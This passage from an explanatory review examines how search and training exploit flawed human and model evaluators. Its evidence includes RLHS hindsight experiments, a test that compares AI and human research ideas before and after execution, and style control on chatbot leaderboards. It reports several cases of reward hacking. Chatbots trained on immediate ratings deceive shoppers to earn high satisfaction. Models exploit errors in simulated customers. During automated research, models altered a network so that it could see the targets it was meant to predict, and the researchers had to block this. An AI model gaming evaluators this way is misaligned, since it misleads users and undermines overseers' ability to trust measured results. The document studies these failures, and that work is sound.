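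Liang and colleagues used two main training methods. In PPO, the chatbot keeps producing new answers, which a preference model scores. In DPO, it learns directly from a fixed set of comparisons. The results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping setting, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1, were:

| Training | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
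| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Immediate feedback produced nearly perfect ratings but very poor purchases. Partial hindsight brought ratings much closer to utility and also raised utility, so it did not reduce exploitation merely by stopping progress. Utility was still only 0.18, compared with 0 for a customer who never buys anything. Under immediate feedback, PPO did more damage than DPO. This is a bad sign for human-steered search, which, like PPO, keeps producing new candidates for the evaluator to judge. The pattern was the same for restaurants and courses, where immediate feedback raised ratings but lowered utility, while hindsight raised utility substantially.

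Two hundred participants then tried two of the chatbots, both versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO. Each participant took on one of ten shopping tasks, talked to one of the chatbots through prepared questions and answers, and rated it. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep the item or return it.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
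|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

This is the best evidence for the method, because the judges were people and they rated the honest chatbot almost the same as the other one until they saw the outcome. But the participants were playing a role, with a requirement set by the experimenters and none of their own money at stake.

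Training on shopping alone also changed how Llama-3-8B did on unrelated tests. On TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests, its average accuracy on questions about invented information rose from 0.44 to 0.50 with hindsight and fell to 0.43 with immediate feedback. Its rate of refusing to give out private email addresses rose from 62% to 71% with hindsight and fell to 58% with immediate feedback. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can tell if an answer contains made-up content, accuracy on question answering barely changed with hindsight (0.57 to 0.58) and fell to 0.50 with immediate feedback. The gains from hindsight are modest but consistent in direction. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports, from further tests of the models trained on immediate feedback, that this kind of training systematically increases indifference to truth.

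### Do ratings really depend on predictions?

The argument assumes that people rate an output highly because they expect good results from it, but they may also just enjoy the conversation. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 198 people revise emails with advice from one of four versions of an assistant, and another 200 discuss policy questions with one of the versions. In a separate test where a user repeatedly challenged the assistant's answers, the version told to put accuracy before agreement kept to the truth 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version. People nevertheless rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying. A model graded the final emails and found no significant difference in quality.

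People dislike hearing that they are wrong, so ratings can diverge from accuracy even when the output hasn't misled anyone about the future. Showing evaluators the outcome may not remove this error. If a flattering assistant and a more accurate one lead to equally good emails, evaluators can still prefer the flattering one.

### If the simulator is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator's errors matter less than a person's, because the output can't make them worse. In the television example, suppose the simulator gives the unsuitable television 8K resolution with probability q, whatever the chatbot claimed. The hindsight value of the lie is then q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1. When q is 0.3, that value is −0.4, so honesty still scores higher even though the simulator is wrong 30% of the time. Consistent with this, true utility under PPO fell only from 0.18 to 0.12 when they replaced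 the large simulator with the small chatbot's own model, which simulated outcomes less accurately.

When q is above 0.5, however, the chatbot gains by lying. Nothing it says can raise q, but training can teach it to recommend products for which q is already high. If the simulator overrates one brand, recommendations of that brand will do well in every round. Independence prevents the generator from introducing errors into the simulator, but the generator can still find errors that are already there.

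The simulator also has to predict what people will do, so it must read the output. *LOGIGEN* (2026) shows how this can go wrong. It trained a customer-service model to complete tasks for a simulated customer and rewarded it for putting the right entries in a database. When the simulated customer's replies varied little, the reward rose quickly. But when a different language model played the customer, the retail score peaked after 600–700 training steps and then fell sharply. The score stayed high with the original simulated customer, so the service model had apparently adapted to that customer's habits. Making the simulated customer's replies more random lowered the training reward but prevented the later fall. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) also warns that simulated users often agree with a model's errors and that training can exploit this.

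Liang and colleagues compared their simulated customer's choice of shop with the majority choice of 30 real people in each of ten scenarios, and the two matched every time. This is encouraging, but it would not be very surprising even if the true match rate were 75%. Predicting individuals is harder. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a language model that simulated buyers' responses was right 61.6% of the time, which is too low to replace human evaluation.

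Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their details at the start and quietly changed course after an error instead of complaining. They also rated the service higher than people did, by 18% of the scale in GPT-5.1's case. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, so the problem may persist as models improve.

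Even an accurate outcome can mislead if it is incomplete. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Dishwasher A had them for $950 and B had them for $770, but the chatbot trained on partial hindsight said that only A did. The customer bought A, for a utility of 770/950, or about 0.81. Partial hindsight would show this customer only that A's racks adjust, while oracle hindsight would also show that B had them for less. A search that simulates only its winners has the same problem, since nobody learns how the rejected candidates would have done.

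### When the simulator has to read the candidate

In the shopping experiments, the chatbot's answer is separate from the television, so a simulator can look up the television's features and ignore the chatbot's claims. In human-steered generative search, the simulator often has to predict the consequences of the candidate itself. For example, it has to read a research proposal to predict what the proposal will lead to. The output is then part of w, so the main reason to trust the hindsight value no longer applies. A confident but mistaken proposal could sway the simulator just as it sways a person.

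In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of published ideas to predict which idea in a pair would do better on benchmarks. The model was right on 77% of 1,585 later pairs. On a set of 45 pairs, it scored 64.4%, while the majority vote of five experts scored 48.9%.

They then had a language model suggest features the system might rely on, such as mathematical complexity, and tested 289 of them. Accuracy averaged 81.3% when the better idea had more of the feature and 68.5% when it did not. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas made little difference. The system is fairly robust, but it slightly favours complex and specialised ideas. Wen, Si and colleagues suggest using it to train idea generators, but they did not test this. Such training would repeatedly reward ideas that exploit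 these biases.

### Pictures and poems

Liang and colleagues assume that an output's value lies in what it leads to, but they claim this only for "many settings". The assumption holds for a book cover meant to sell the book, but hardly for a butterfly image that a Picbreeder user breeds for fun, because the main consequence of that image is that someone looks at it again.

To find out whether the user will still like the butterfly in a week, it is easier and more reliable to wait and ask them than to simulate their answer. A simulator that tried to predict it would be one more preference model, with the usual faults. For a picture, a pause can be a real consequence, because people normally use a picture by living with it.

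### Would it undervalue a new idea?

No study has measured whether rating after simulated consequences preserves or removes novel candidates. The RLHS experiments couldn't have shown this, since the chatbots chose from three listed products. *MOOSE-Chem3* (2025) ranks chemistry hypotheses using simulated laboratory results, which is closer to a search over ideas. But its simulator relies on chemists' insights and existing assumptions, which a novel hypothesis might contradict.

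There is good theoretical reason to expect flattening from a simulator built on past data, because a sensible forecaster who knows little about a case predicts something close to the average. Suppose past ideas had an average quality of 5, and the simulator gives its evidence about an idea a weight of 0.9 if the idea is familiar but only 0.2 if it is unfamiliar, with the remaining weight on the average. A familiar idea with a quality of 8 gets a prediction of 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 5 = 7.7. An unfamiliar idea with a quality of 10 gets only 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6, so it ranks lower despite being better. The forecasts may be right on average, but a search that always picks the highest one will keep discarding its best unfamiliar ideas. For example, a simulator trained on the medical literature of 1980 would probably have predicted that antibiotics do nothing for ulcers.

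The evidence from Wen, Si and colleagues is mixed. Their system favoured old ideas when it looked up earlier papers and used only the abstracts, and summaries of the full papers reduced this bias. The final version was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older idea had won. But a recent idea is not necessarily a novel one, and journals and conferences are less likely to publish new methods that failed. On 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out, accuracy was 63.6%, but with so few pairs the true figure could be anywhere from about chance to about 80%. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reached 77.1% with a small model, again by learning from past results.

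A simulator that calculates outcomes from physical laws need not have this bias. In the earlier gearbox example, a mechanical simulation could show that the new version turns, even if it closely resembles the forty that jammed. People could then keep a candidate they would have dismissed on sight. This is most plausible in engineering, where the laws are well known, and least plausible for research ideas pursued because nobody yet knows how they will turn out.

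When only past data are available, it would help if the simulator reported a range of outcomes instead of a single forecast. The unfamiliar idea in the example has a lower average forecast than the familiar one, but probably a much wider range. A search could reserve some of its budget for testing such candidates in the real world.

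## Judging ideas after they have been carried out

A persuasive research proposal can bias a simulator as well as a person, but it can't change the result of an experiment. Carrying out an idea therefore gives evaluators evidence that doesn't come from the proposal, though it takes much longer than RLHS's approach of simulating the idea's consequences.

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) reports the first large test of this with people. In an earlier study, the same team had collected research ideas from experts and from an AI system running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Other researchers had scored the written ideas without knowing which were which. For the new study, the team recruited 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas.

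Every idea was a new way of prompting language models, on one of seven topics such as social bias, coding or factual accuracy. The 43 participants chose topics they preferred, and each received a random idea from those topics without learning its source. They could change details of the experiments but not the method. On average, they spent 103 hours on an idea, then handed in their code and a short paper. Another 58 researchers, who didn't know the sources either, wrote 181 reviews, or four to five per project. The average scores out of ten were:

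| | Human ideas, as written | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, as written | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Human ideas kept almost the same scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness, while AI ideas fell by 1.05, 1.76 and 1.88 points.

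The AI ideas went from leading to trailing on all four measures, but the evidence for this reversal is weak. If each review counts as a separate observation, the human ideas were significantly better on excitement, effectiveness, overall quality and technical soundness, though not on novelty. But reviews of the same project aren't independent. When an experiment fails, all five of its reviewers will probably mark it down, so counting them separately treats one failure as five. Averaging the reviews of each project leaves 43 observations, and none of the differences is then significant.

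The larger fall in the AI ideas' scores is significant even with one observation per idea. Si, Hashimoto and Yang attribute this to comparing each idea with itself, which cancels out differences in quality between ideas. That is probably not the main reason, because an idea's scores before and after execution were barely correlated, so subtracting one from the other cancels very little. The effect is larger. On effectiveness, the AI ideas led by 1.17 points before execution and trailed by 0.66 after, a difference of 1.83 points that comes mostly from the lead they lost.

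### Was the work done badly?

Poor execution of the AI ideas doesn't seem to explain the fall. Reviewers rated the finished projects about equally faithful to the original ideas (6.42 out of ten for AI ideas and 6.48 for human ones) and gave the code the same average score. Participants made about three changes per idea in both groups, all to experimental details.

Reviewers were bothered when participants replaced human evaluation with automatic evaluation to save time and money, as happened with six AI ideas. A reviewer of the written idea "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting" had praised its plan to use native speakers, but a reviewer of the finished version, which used a language model as the judge, found it hard to tell whether the method had helped. Leaving out these six ideas did not change the conclusion, since the scores of the remaining AI ideas still fell by 1.11, 1.84 and 1.92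 points on the same three measures.

The participants with AI ideas also spent less time on them, 94 hours on average compared with 113. Si, Hashimoto and Yang consider this normal variation in a small sample. The difference could also mean that the AI ideas were simpler, or that people gave up on them sooner.

Reviewers clearly had different information once the ideas had been carried out. Reviewers of the written ideas often assumed that a method would work, and one said that an idea would be worth publishing if the experiments showed significant improvements. Reviewers of the finished papers could see whether the experiments showed such improvements. They also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs, which reviewers of the written ideas had almost entirely overlooked.

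### Exploitation or guesswork?

Written ideas are hard to judge. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) repeatedly split the reviewers' ratings for each of 98 of the written ideas into two groups. Most of these ideas had only two ratings, and the correlation between the groups averaged just 0.26 for novelty and 0.12 for feasibility. This much noise helps explain why the scores for written ideas predicted so little about the scores after execution.

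But random errors can't explain why only the AI ideas' scores fell so far. Participants received ideas at random, regardless of their ratings, so ratings that were too high or too low should roughly cancel out in both groups. Reviewers must have overrated some feature that was more common in the AI ideas. Mathematical complexity is one possibility, since Wen, Si and colleagues found that it often misled experts predicting which of two ideas would work better. Ambitious plans, such as recruiting native speakers, may also mislead reviewers.

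Whether this counts as exploitation depends on how the AI ideas came to have such features. In the earlier study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto had the AI system generate 4,000 short ideas per topic, remove duplicates and rank the rest in a tournament. If the ranking favoured the same impressive features as the human reviewers, it would have selected the ideas that people were most likely to overrate, which would be exploitation even though the reviewers' scores never fed back into the search. But Claude may write every proposal in an impressive way, in which case the selection did not add to the overrating. Someone could test this by carrying out a random sample of the rejected ideas and checking whether their scores fall as far as those of the selected ideas.

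The fall in novelty scores is puzzling, because running an experiment doesn't change how much an idea differs from earlier work. Seeing the full method may have helped reviewers recognise a familiar idea under a new name. Alternatively, disappointing results may have lowered their opinion of the whole project. Ideas that lost more points overall also tended to lose more for novelty, with a correlation of 0.81. If disappointment is the explanation, judging ideas after execution could cause flattening, because a new idea that fails at the first attempt would also lose credit for being new.

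### Newer models

No one appears to have repeated this study with a newer model and human reviewers. The closest work is *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), which gave seven recent papers on language processing to six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and asked for small follow-up experiments. Other copies of the models attempted all 415 proposals, and models also did all the judging. The judging models rated 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those both went beyond the original paper and were not obvious. Current models can evidently propose many ideas that hold up when tried. But the study had no human ideas for comparison, so it can't show whether the gap has closed.

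Each proposal stated in advance what result would count as a success. The less obvious experiments succeeded less often, although they were sound, valuable and new at least as often as the others. This fits Yang and Shi's finding that less obvious hypotheses were true less often. Half of the sound experiments that did not succeed still produced informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis. A search that rewards only successes would discard these experiments and move towards obvious ones.

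Comparisons in other settings also suggest that AI systems are better at execution than at finding new ideas. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) compared 912 AI-generated economics papers with 41 by people, and attributed about 71% of the gap in quality to the ideas and 29% to their execution. However, models judged the papers, and those that scored the ideas were trained on where past papers were published. All 41 human papers came from two leading journals, which gave them a built-in advantage. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes AI agents that wrote 936 papers with code and reviewed each other's work over twelve weeks. The agents checked results reliably when they ran the code, but produced few new ideas.

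### Letting the results steer the search

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses the results of each round of ideas to guide the next. A language model proposes ideas, a model writes the code for each one, and a cluster of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, runs the experiments. The system scores each idea by its measured performance, without a human or model judge.

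They used two research problems:

- *Training a small language model from scratch.* Each idea gets 25 minutes of training. The score is 1 divided by the validation loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen.
- *Teaching a small model to solve maths problems.* The ideas try to improve on GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. The score is the share of validation problems that the model solves.

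The first method was evolutionary search. In each round, the model combined the strengths of earlier ideas that had beaten the baseline and proposed others meant to be completely different. The share of combinations grew over ten rounds. The best result on the maths problem was 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for the baseline and 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. This was the highest of 500 scores on the same validation problems, so it probably includes some luck. On the other problem, the best idea cut the time to reach a target loss from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but the human record was 2.1 minutes. Of the three models tested, only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas as the search continued.

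Si, Yang and colleagues' second method was to use reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B, the model that proposed the ideas, to earn higher scores. The average score rose from 0.253 to 0.343 on the maths problem and from 0.194 to 0.246 on the language-model problem, but the best score in each round showed no clear upward trend. On the language-model problem, the number of ideas that were one of two simple changes rose from 51 of the first 128 to 119 of 128 by the end. One change replaced one standard way of rescaling the network's internal values with another, and the other averaged the network's weights over recent training steps.

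### Why ambitious ideas lost

An idea whose code failed to run got a score of zero. Its expected score was therefore

chance that the code runs × average score if it runs.

On the language-model problem, the baseline's loss was 3.255, for a score of 1/3.255, or 0.307. The best idea from the evolutionary search reached a loss of 3.141, for a score of 0.318. That is only 3.6% higher, so a 3.5% risk of failure would cancel the advantage. An equally good idea that fails half the time has an expected score of 0.159, while a harmless adjustment that always runs gets about 0.307.

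The higher average may not mean that the ideas improved. If every idea that ran had scored the same as the baseline, the average would still have risen from 0.194 to 0.246 because the share of ideas that ran rose from 63% to 80%. This is consistent with the training records, in which ideas that followed longer reasoning failed more often and the model's reasoning became much shorter during training.

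A score of zero can also be a poor measure of an idea's quality. During the evolutionary search on the maths problem, Claude Opus 4.5 suggested a tighter limit on how far training could change the model's treatment of the early words in an answer. This worked, scoring 59.8%. A more elaborate version, which also adjusted the limit for each group of answers, failed to run. It might have been better or worse, but reinforcement learning would have treated it as worthless. Judging ideas by real outcomes therefore introduces its own evaluator error, because the score also depends on whether the system can build the idea. *IdeaScientist* (2026) likewise warns that execution mixes the quality of an idea with skill in implementing it.

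Evolutionary search copes better with failures than reinforcement learning does because it builds on whatever worked. If nine ambitious ideas fail and a tenth beats everything else, the search can develop the tenth. Reinforcement learning makes ambitious ideas less likely if their average score is low. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, since the evolutionary search used stronger models than Qwen3-30B.

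Si, Yang and colleagues tried showing the model ideas from the previous round, rewarding longer reasoning and penalising similarity to earlier ideas. The penalty kept the ideas varied, but none of the three changes clearly improved performance in the early rounds, and the researchers stopped the runs. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026), two language models reviewed these results and proposed different next steps, one a system that could implement more complex ideas and the other a better training objective.

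Changing the objective looks like the better fix, because no system is likely to implement difficult ideas with a failure rate below 3.5%. One option is to give failed ideas the baseline's score instead of zero. An idea that fails half the time but otherwise matches the best result would then average 0.313, slightly more than the harmless adjustment. But the model would lose nothing by proposing ideas that can never run.

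Measured outcomes can also be exploited. While Si, Yang and colleagues were developing their system, models several times changed the network in a way that let it see the words it was supposed to predict. This lowers the loss without improving the network. The researchers prevented it by making the network predict one word at a time during evaluation and by fixing the evaluation settings.

An idea can also be dropped even when its code runs without crashing. *REI* (2026) found that, under reinforcement learning, a model proposing improvements to recommender systems, which suggest products or videos to users, concentrated on a few types of method. A change to the training objective can raise the score quickly, whereas a new way of representing a user's different interests may bring smaller gains at first but larger ones after further work. A search that measures both immediately will tend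 to drop the new representation.

### When recognition takes years

Citations give some idea of how long a new idea's value can take to show. Ke and colleagues describe 2017 research finding that novel papers did not receive significantly more citations in the short term but were more likely to become highly cited in the long term. The novel papers also tended to appear in less prestigious journals. *Forsaking your own* (2025) traces the study of delayed recognition back to Eugene Garfield, who used citation records to find papers that scientists had long ignored. His work on the subject was also slow to gain recognition. In 2004, another researcher renamed these long-ignored papers "sleeping beauties".

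*Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025) describes a way to measure the delay. Let c_t be the number of citations a paper receives in year t. Draw a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to its peak year, and let l_t be the height of that line. The Sleeping Beauty index adds up

(l_t − c_t) / max(1, c_t)

over the years up to the peak. Suppose a paper gets no citations in years 0 to 9 and then 20 in year 10. The line rises by two a year, so the index is 0 + 2 + 4 + … + 18 = 90. A paper that climbs steadily to 20 citations a year has an index of 0. After the first five years, the steady paper has 20 citations in total and the sleeping beauty has none, so anyone who judged them then would keep the steady paper, even if the sleeping beauty later proved more valuable.

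These studies can't establish how long a search should wait. Some papers probably become useful only after another discovery, and papers that never gain recognition don't appear in the statistics as delayed. Citations also measure attention, which can come late or early for reasons unrelated to quality.

*HindSight* (2026) tests generated ideas by checking whether later papers resemble them. Ideas that a model judge rated as more novel matched later papers less often (correlation −0.29). *HindSight* concludes that the judge fails to distinguish ideas that sound original from ones that anticipate where research is going. That may be right, but the test favours ideas that other researchers were about to have, and an idea ahead of its time would fail it.

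### The cost of real outcomes

Participants in the study by Si, Hashimoto and Yang earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and reviewers earned $50 per review. Pay totaled about $123,000, or $2,900 per idea, before computing costs. At that price, a search with 15 candidates per round, as in Picbreeder, would cost about $860,000 for 20 rounds. With three months per round, as participants had in the study, it would take five years.

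Automation makes small computer experiments much cheaper. In Kanke's study, proposing and running five experiments cost an average of $15 when a single model proposed them and $24 when a team did, but each experiment had at most 45 minutes on one GPU. The reinforcement learning run on the language-model problem needed up to 1,024 GPUs at once for 68 rounds of 25 minutes, or as much as 29,000 GPU-hours.

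Physical experiments are harder to speed up. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports on a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that AI helps researchers less in the laboratory than elsewhere. *AI Scientists「终极大考」* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes an example from Anthropic in which Claude designed 318,000 proteins in 64 hours. A laboratory tested 211 of them, and 17 met the target. Screening therefore rejected roughly 1,500 designs for every one tested. If the screening wrongly rejects a certain kind of design, the laboratory results will never show the error.

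Someone also bears the consequences when a trial fails. The researchers who carried out the AI and human ideas were paid and could keep developing their projects for publication, so a bad idea mostly wasted their time. Barry Marshall, one of the doctors behind the bacterial theory of ulcers, took a bigger risk in 1984 when he drank a culture of the bacteria, which inflamed his stomach. More often, the risk falls on people who had no part in choosing the idea. If a search tried 15 teaching methods on equal groups of pupils and kept the best one, 14 out of 15 pupils would have been taught with a method that the search then discarded.

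Consent, small trials and rules for stopping early can limit the harm. But ethics committees usually approve a small change to a familiar treatment more readily than a new treatment with unknown risks. This caution protects patients, but a search that relied on real trials would therefore collect the least evidence about its most novel candidates.

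## Hiding or subtracting surface features

Real trials are slow and expensive, so designers also look for safeguards that keep people's quick judgments and take out only what misleads them. If people overrate long answers, for example, a designer can try to stop length from counting. There are four main ways to do this:

- *Removing the feature.* A program strips the bold text from every answer, or cuts all answers to the same length, before anyone sees them.
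- *Telling evaluators to ignore it.* The instructions ask people to judge accuracy and disregard length. Retraining a preference model can have a similar effect.
- *Subtracting its effect.* People see the answers as they are. A statistician then estimates how much length adds to their ratings and takes that amount off.
- *Hiding who made the candidate.* Evaluators see the whole work but not the author's name.

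All four methods work only on features that somebody has thought of. In the earlier example, where error had four times the variance of quality, the best-looking of 1,000 candidates had an average quality of only 1.45. Suppose four unrelated surface features each supply a quarter of that error. Removing one lowers error's share of the winner's score from 80% to 75% and raises the winner's average quality to 1.62. This helps, but the search can still exploit the other three features.

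### Attractive faces

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, tested whether different instructions can stop people from favouring pretty faces. They recruited 51 people online and kept the answers of 47. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces, believing that a program had generated all of them, though half were real photographs. Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and the others by "aesthetic preference". Both groups also rated how attractive, trustworthy and familiar each face was, from 0 to 100.

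Mannering and colleagues used the two photographs in each set as a control. One generated face may be both prettier and more realistic than another, but two photographs should be about equally realistic, so a preference between them probably has little to do with fidelity. Participants tended to rank the photograph they found more attractive higher, both under the aesthetic instruction (p = 0.0006) and under the fidelity instruction (p = 0.0018). The fidelity instruction reduced this bias (p = 0.028) but did not remove it. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so the ranking may have influenced the rating.

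The researchers then simulated a leaderboard with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. They took the less attractive photograph (34 out of 100 on average) and the more attractive generated face (68) from each set. Over 10,000 simulations based on the participants' rankings, the generated faces finished about 124 points ahead, equivalent to winning 67% of comparisons. When the researchers instead paired the more attractive photographs (64) with the less attractive generated faces (54), the photographs led by 12 points.

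Changing the instruction made little difference to the larger lead, which was 131 points among people told to rank by aesthetic preference and 117 among those told to rank by fidelity. The researchers picked these pairs to show what could go wrong, so the figures don't measure the distortion on any real leaderboard.

### From people's bias to a search

Preference models appear to learn the same bias. Mannering and colleagues used software to edit 40 facial attributes, one at a time, in 100 faces. In four of the five preference models they tested, attractiveness correlated more strongly with the score than any other attribute did (0.49 to 0.68). For the fifth, ImageReward, the correlation was 0.30. ImageReward's developers had asked annotators to rank pictures by fidelity, harmlessness and match to the prompt, which fits the finding that wording helps. The edits may have changed more than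 attractiveness, but HPSv3's scores also correlated with attractiveness, at 0.35, in each of two collections of real photographs.

A search can turn this bias into a complete failure to follow instructions. The researchers asked image generators for "a photo of an unattractive face", then adjusted each picture's random starting noise over 20 steps to raise its HPSv2.1 score. Another model rated the attractiveness of the results from 0 to 1. For one generator, PixArt-α, the search raised the average rating from 0.15 to 0.87. HPSv2.1 is supposed to reward pictures that match the prompt, but its score rose as the faces became more attractive.

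To correct the scores, Mannering and colleagues subtracted an amount that depends on attractiveness. If S is the original score and A the predicted attractiveness, then

corrected score = S + b × A + c.

They chose the numbers b and c to minimise

(squared change in the scores) + λ × (mutual information between A and the corrected score).

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and is zero when they are independent. The first term keeps the scores close to the originals, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. They fitted b and c on 1,000 pictures and tested them on another 9,000. For HPSv3 and pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between score and attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09, so the share of the variation in scores that attractiveness accounted for fell from about 11% to less than 1%. The correction worked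 about as well for the other models, leaving correlations between −0.01 and 0.11.

However, this test only rescored existing pictures. Nobody has run a new search with the corrected score, which would be a harder test because the search could also exploit the attractiveness predictor's errors. The predictor agreed with human labels on only 81% of test photographs, so a search might find faces that people consider attractive but the predictor rates as unattractive.

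### Jargon, flattery and vagueness

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for similar biases in preference models for text, studying length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to have more of one feature, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. Comparing the two rewrites with each other, rather than with the original answer, helped cancel out side effects of the rewriting. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and their majority vote served as the standard.

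The preference models disagreed with people in 39.4% of cases on average, and in more than half for jargon and vagueness. All four had learned from the same collection of choices. In a sample of those choices, annotators preferred the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two contained it. The models seem to have exaggerated this slight preference. Prompted language models had more trouble with flattery, choosing the flattering answer roughly 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

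Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the preference models on extra examples in which a good answer beat a worse one with the unwanted feature added. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The models had not favoured lists or flattery more than people did, so the retraining overcorrected. Designers need to know how much of a preference people share before removing it.

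### Subtracting style from votes

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a way to adjust its ranking for length and formatting, known as style control. With a single style feature, the formula is

P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B + γ × d).

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two chatbots, d is the difference in style between their answers, and γ is how strongly that difference affects votes. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%.

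For example, *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated a γ of 0.39 for length in one set of votes, with d in standard deviations. Suppose people slightly prefer chatbot B at equal length, so β_A − β_B = −0.2, but A's answers are one standard deviation longer. A then wins with probability logistic(−0.2 + 0.39), or about 55%, compared with 45% at equal length. Style control would therefore reverse the raw ranking and put B first.

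Statistical software estimates the strengths and γ together from all the votes. It can separate them because voters compare the same chatbots many times, with varying gaps in answer length. But an answer may be longer because it contains more useful content. Part of γ then reflects the value of that content, and subtracting the length effect penalises complete answers.

### Is bold text style or substance?

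A study of the French government's compar:IA site shows how hard it is to separate style from substance. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) applied style control to 127,092 votes on 116 chatbots. When the formula included only formatting, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 20.4% higher odds of winning. The figure dropped to 11.0% after they added length and linguistic features such as vocabulary variety. In an otherwise even contest, these increases correspond to winning 54.6% and 52.6% of votes.

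Both calculations used the same votes. Longer answers tend to have more bold text, so when the formula omits length, some of the effect of length is attributed to bold text. Even the 11.0% may include the effect of something the formula still omits, such as accuracy or clarity. Formatting can also improve an answer. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies in which cues such as headings and emphasis helped people learn from teaching materials.

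Controlling for more features doesn't solve this problem. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended style control to emoji and emotional tone, but Arena, as the site is now called, cautions that a positive tone may correlate with better answers.

In the French study, the full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 chatbots by at least ten places. On compar:IA's live ranking in July 2026, turning on the site's own style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. When Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with seven capability benchmarks, the ranking adjusted for formatting agreed slightly less with all seven than the raw ranking did. The differences were small enough to be chance, so there is no good evidence that either ranking is more accurate.

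Bold text mattered less in longer conversations. With all features included, a one-standard-deviation increase in bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds after a single question but only 3.1% after several. Perhaps people rely less on formatting once they have seen more of a chatbot's work. However, users decide whether to continue, so the two groups of conversations may differ in other ways.

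Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings and running an experiment that randomly changes the formatting while keeping the content the same. The experiment would show whether formatting itself wins votes, but not whether those votes are mistakes, because voters may sometimes be right to prefer clear formatting.

### When votes train the next version

Huang and colleagues used people's votes as feedback for further training, as well as for ranking. Ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model, and visitors compared the results. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. Each agent then received the votes on its own chatbot and had three more days to improve it before a second round of voting. Both rounds included a chatbot made by NVIDIA as a fixed reference.

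After style control, eight of the ten chatbots had gained on the reference, with a median gain of 28 points across all ten. Their benchmark results barely changed. The chatbot trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash improved most, from 207 points behind the reference to 35 behind. Its median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens (words or pieces of words). Many of its original answers were probably too short to be useful, so at least some of its improvement is likely real. The chatbot trained by GPT-6 Astra stayed level with the reference while its median answer shrank from 519 to 305 tokens.

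The agents received the raw votes, and the researchers applied style control only when they rated the results, so the experiment didn't test whether subtracting style from the feedback would have made the agents' chatbots better. The estimate of γ for length rose from 0.17 in the first round to 0.39 in the second, though the estimates are uncertain enough that the rise could be chance. If people's response to length does change as the answers change, a search would need to estimate the correction again in each round.

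### Does removing a bias free other styles?

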